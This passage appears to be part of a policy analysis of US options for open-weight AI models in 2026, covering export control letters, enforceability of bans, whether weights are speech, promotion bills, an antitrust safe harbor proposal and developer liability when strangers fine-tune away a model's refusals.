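Commerce issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic in an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The order didn't depend on the Diffusion rule, and Commerce didn't have to consult the public or write a new regulation first.

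The legal basis for the order was uncertain because Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets an answer. An open release avoids that question because the files themselves cross the border. The government would instead have to address the export rules' exclusion for published technology.

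If Commerce had sent Amazon such a letter the day before Amazon uploaded Ergo, the exclusion might not have protected the weights, because they weren't public yet. Amazon could have replied that the regulations leave companies free to publish, and it isn't clear who would have won. Commerce could also narrow the exclusion by regulation, as it has done for some encryption software and some files for 3D-printing guns, which remain controlled even after somebody posts them online.

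*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". For an American release, the obvious point is just before the upload, when one company holds all the copies. For foreign models, Washington has to act earlier, on the chips used to train them or on the American services that foreign developers distill. Amodei wants controls on both.

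A letter that stopped an open release might also be harder to get lifted. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that Commerce withdrew its order to Anthropic after nearly three weeks, once the company had agreed to more safeguards. Amazon could offer to train Ergo to refuse more requests, but officials would know that users could train the refusals away. Cody also argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That argument would help Amazon, as long as Ergo was no more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

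A House bill introduced in July 2026, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, would give the government a more direct power to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). For an open-weight model, such an order would matter mainly before release.

The companies behind the July letter oppose early restrictions of this kind, and Anthropic's published proposals don't include export controls on American open weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, made one of the harshest recent criticisms of open weights. He called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which disputes the claim. Even if Ball is right, his argument is about investment and gives the government no security reason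 to block a release.

Schiffer (2026) argues in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow Chinese developers, who already publish stronger models.

### Could the government enforce a ban?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whether the ban applies to publishers or users.

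A ban on publishing model weights would be fairly easy to enforce against American companies. Only a handful can train a model like Ergo, and all have offices, bank accounts and data centers in the United States. An employee could still leak the weights, and a company could move its open-model work abroad, but most companies would obey.

A ban on possessing or using the models would be much harder to enforce. The smaller version of Ergo fits on an ordinary hard drive, and people can share it directly, without Hugging Face. A platform that wanted to help would struggle to recognize the forbidden files. It could compare each upload with a digital fingerprint of the original, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Testing how every upload behaves would be slow and expensive, and a fine-tuned copy may behave quite differently from the original.

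Such a ban would mainly affect people who follow the law, because a criminal gang would keep its copy even if a bank deleted its own. The Atlantic Council makes a similar argument against banning Chinese models. It advises regulating "conduct, not code" and warns that a ban could hurt American startups and researchers who use the models. This advice works less well for dangers that the police can't deal with afterwards, such as an epidemic, which wouldn't stop if they prosecuted the person who released the virus.

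### Are weights speech?

If publishing weights is speech, a law requiring permission first is a prior restraint, which American courts are more reluctant to allow than any other restriction on speech. The closest precedents come from challenges to 1990s rules that required a government licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favor. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects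 source code.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights, because people write and read source code, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. That seems to describe accurately how people use weights. Researchers can learn a great deal from a model's weights, but they do so by running experiments on them rather than by reading them.

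Other lawyers disagree. One Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be treated as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and restrict no more than necessary. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Supreme Court's protection of editorial control covers a company's choice of training data and guardrails. If he is right, a developer could challenge even a law that required it to filter virology papers out of its training data.

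The government might win even if weights are speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that courts have repeatedly upheld limits on source code because of what the code does. In 2001, an appeals court let a judge bar a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the program was speech. A court upheld the ban on distributing such tools again in 2024, in Judge Pillard's opinion in *Matthew Green v. DOJ*. But that challenge was harder to win because the people suing had dropped the claims about their own projects and asked the court to strike down the law entirely. These precedents would be good support for a rule against publishing models that can break into hospitals, but not for one against models that express certain political opinions.

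A case about gun files suggests that a publisher could lose in practice without any court deciding whether weights are speech. Defense Distributed sued after the State Department stopped it from posting files for 3D-printed guns. An appeals court refused to let it post them during the lawsuit, because nobody could recall the files if the government later won. The parties settled without resolving whether the files were protected speech. The same reasoning applies easily to weights, which also can't be recalled once posted. A lawsuit can last for years, and a competitive model may be obsolete within a year, so a temporary order blocking a release could destroy most of its commercial value.

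*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the basic procedural protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to prove that it could lawfully ban a film, and had to approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The court then had to decide promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission just because they dislike the applicant.

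The companies' proposals already include some of these safeguards. Anthropic's framework lists court approval for each remedy as an option, and OpenAI's deadline for the government tester, which Khan criticized, is close to what *Freedman* would require. Such a deadline protects publishers from delay, but it also means that some models will be released before anyone has finished testing them. The White House's August framework would fare badly if it became compulsory, because its threshold is classified and a developer can't challenge a standard it isn't allowed to see.

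### Promotion and public computing

The main bill to promote American open models is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, from Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. Only a House subcommittee had approved it, on September 1, 2026, though some coverage described Congress as advancing the bill. It would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models by identifying barriers and coordinating with companies, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). Commerce would also publicize the risks of models from foreign adversaries. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called this a sign of "deep-seated anxiety" about China's progress.

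The bill would bring customers to publishers such as Meta, Amazon and Reflection AI, and it seems to require little of them. It fits the July letter, which favored support over restriction. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) also backed calls for more American open models two weeks after the vote, though that isn't an endorsement of this bill. The added risk to the public is small, because the bill promotes models that companies would probably publish anyway. But Commerce could mislead customers if it warned only about foreign models, since users can remove refusals from American ones too.

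The bill is unlikely to become law soon. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so a supporter would have to reintroduce this one in a House that Democrats control. The idea still has Republican support. In November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

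Public computing would help developers that can't afford to train large models. The bipartisan House draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would give a permanent legal basis to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. This National Science Foundation program provides data, training and other resources for AI development, according to FedScoop. At 2024 prices, the computing to train a model like Inkling costs about $11 million, so $100 million would pay for nine such models, which would help Ai2 far more than Amazon.

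The July letter's signatories want the government to expand access to computing, which several of them sell. Taxpayers would lose money if a funded model turned out to be useless, and they might also end up funding a dangerous one. The government could reduce the second risk by requiring grant recipients to test altered copies of their models. A company could avoid the tests by declining the grant, so this condition would raise fewer constitutional problems than a licence.

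### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The safe harbor that the Manhattan Institute proposed in October 2026 concerns antitrust law, not misuse. The leading closed laboratories have asked Congress for legal protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation by Chinese companies. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse service to the same suspicious customers, those customers might accuse them of illegal collusion.

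Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, a laboratory that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would address irregular releases, which the institute partly blames for China's lead. Competition among companies hosting the models should push prices down toward the cost of computing.

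The closed laboratories want the first half of this trade, but the second half would require them to give away something they now sell. They might refuse the protection, or publish the weakest model that counted as "capable". Congress would have to define that word, perhaps as no more than six months behind the laboratory's best model. It would also have to decide whether a laboratory keeps its protection when a model fails the evaluation. Removing the protection would give the laboratory a reason to look for a lenient evaluator, but keeping it would give the laboratory less reason to build a model that is safe to publish.

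This plan would expose the public to two risks. Competitors allowed to discuss security could also use the meetings to discuss prices or keep out rivals. More strong open-weight models would also be in circulation, each with any dangers its evaluation had missed. In return, the public would get an independent evaluation before each of these releases, which no current American law requires.

### Who pays when a stranger modifies the model?

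Suppose a startup publishes a model. A stranger removes its refusals by fine-tuning it, then uses it to break into a hospital's network, causing $20 million of damage. The stranger goes to prison but has no money, so the hospital sues the startup.

Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would have to show that the startup failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The startup would blame the stranger, who both altered the model and committed the crime. Courts often accept that defense, but less readily when the crime was foreseeable, and everyone in this debate expects users to remove models' refusals. The result would depend especially on whether the startup had tested an altered copy.

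A legislature could protect the startup through an exemption or a safe harbor. An exemption applies because of what the developer or model is, while a safe harbor applies only if the developer does certain things. In this example, the safe harbor would require the startup to test altered copies of its model before release and publish the results.

| Rule | The startup ran the tests | The startup skipped the tests |
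|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | The hospital can sue but has a weaker case | The hospital can sue and has a stronger case |
| Exemption from a duty to test | The same as above | The hospital can still sue, but the startup broke no testing rule |
| Exemption from liability | The hospital can't recover | The hospital can't recover |
| Safe harbor from liability | The hospital can't recover | The hospital can sue |
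| Manhattan Institute's antitrust safe harbor | No effect on the lawsuit | No effect on the lawsuit |

The August framework exempts American open-weight models from a voluntary review, but the exemption does not protect a publisher from a lawsuit by a hospital. Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

A safe harbor gives the startup a reason to run the tests, whereas an exemption from liability removes one. Suppose the tests cost $1 million and lead to changes that cut the chance of such a break-in from 10% to 4%. Expected damage then falls by $1.2 million, from $2 million to $0.8 million, so the tests are worth their cost. With an exemption, the startup saves $1 million by skipping them, and hospitals bear the full $2 million of expected damage. If the startup would otherwise have to pay for the whole loss, a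 safe harbor lets it avoid $2 million in expected liability by spending $1 million on tests. Hospitals then bear the remaining $0.8 million of expected damage.

A safe harbor works only if the startup would otherwise face substantial liability. If courts held it responsible for a tenth of the damage, its expected liability would be $200,000, and it wouldn't spend $1 million to avoid that. The conditions also have to be useful. A startup facing $2 million in expected liability would pay $1 million even for a worthless test if it brought immunity. Since there is still no standard way to test altered copies, a legislature that wrote a safe harbor now could easily choose the wrong conditions and find them hard to change.

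Amodei opposes a safe harbor, and OpenAI opposes "blanket" ones for severe harms. Open publishers have more to gain from a safe harbor, and the AI Alliance's objection to liability for other people's uses could support one, but the July letter contains no request for it.

A law could give the publisher an exemption or a safe harbor without protecting companies that host the model. If the stranger had rented the altered model from a hosting company, that company could have seen the attack and stopped it. Truth on the Market favors looking to the firms that provide access to models. That would put responsibility on a company able to act, but it would not have helped the hospital if the stranger had used his own computer.
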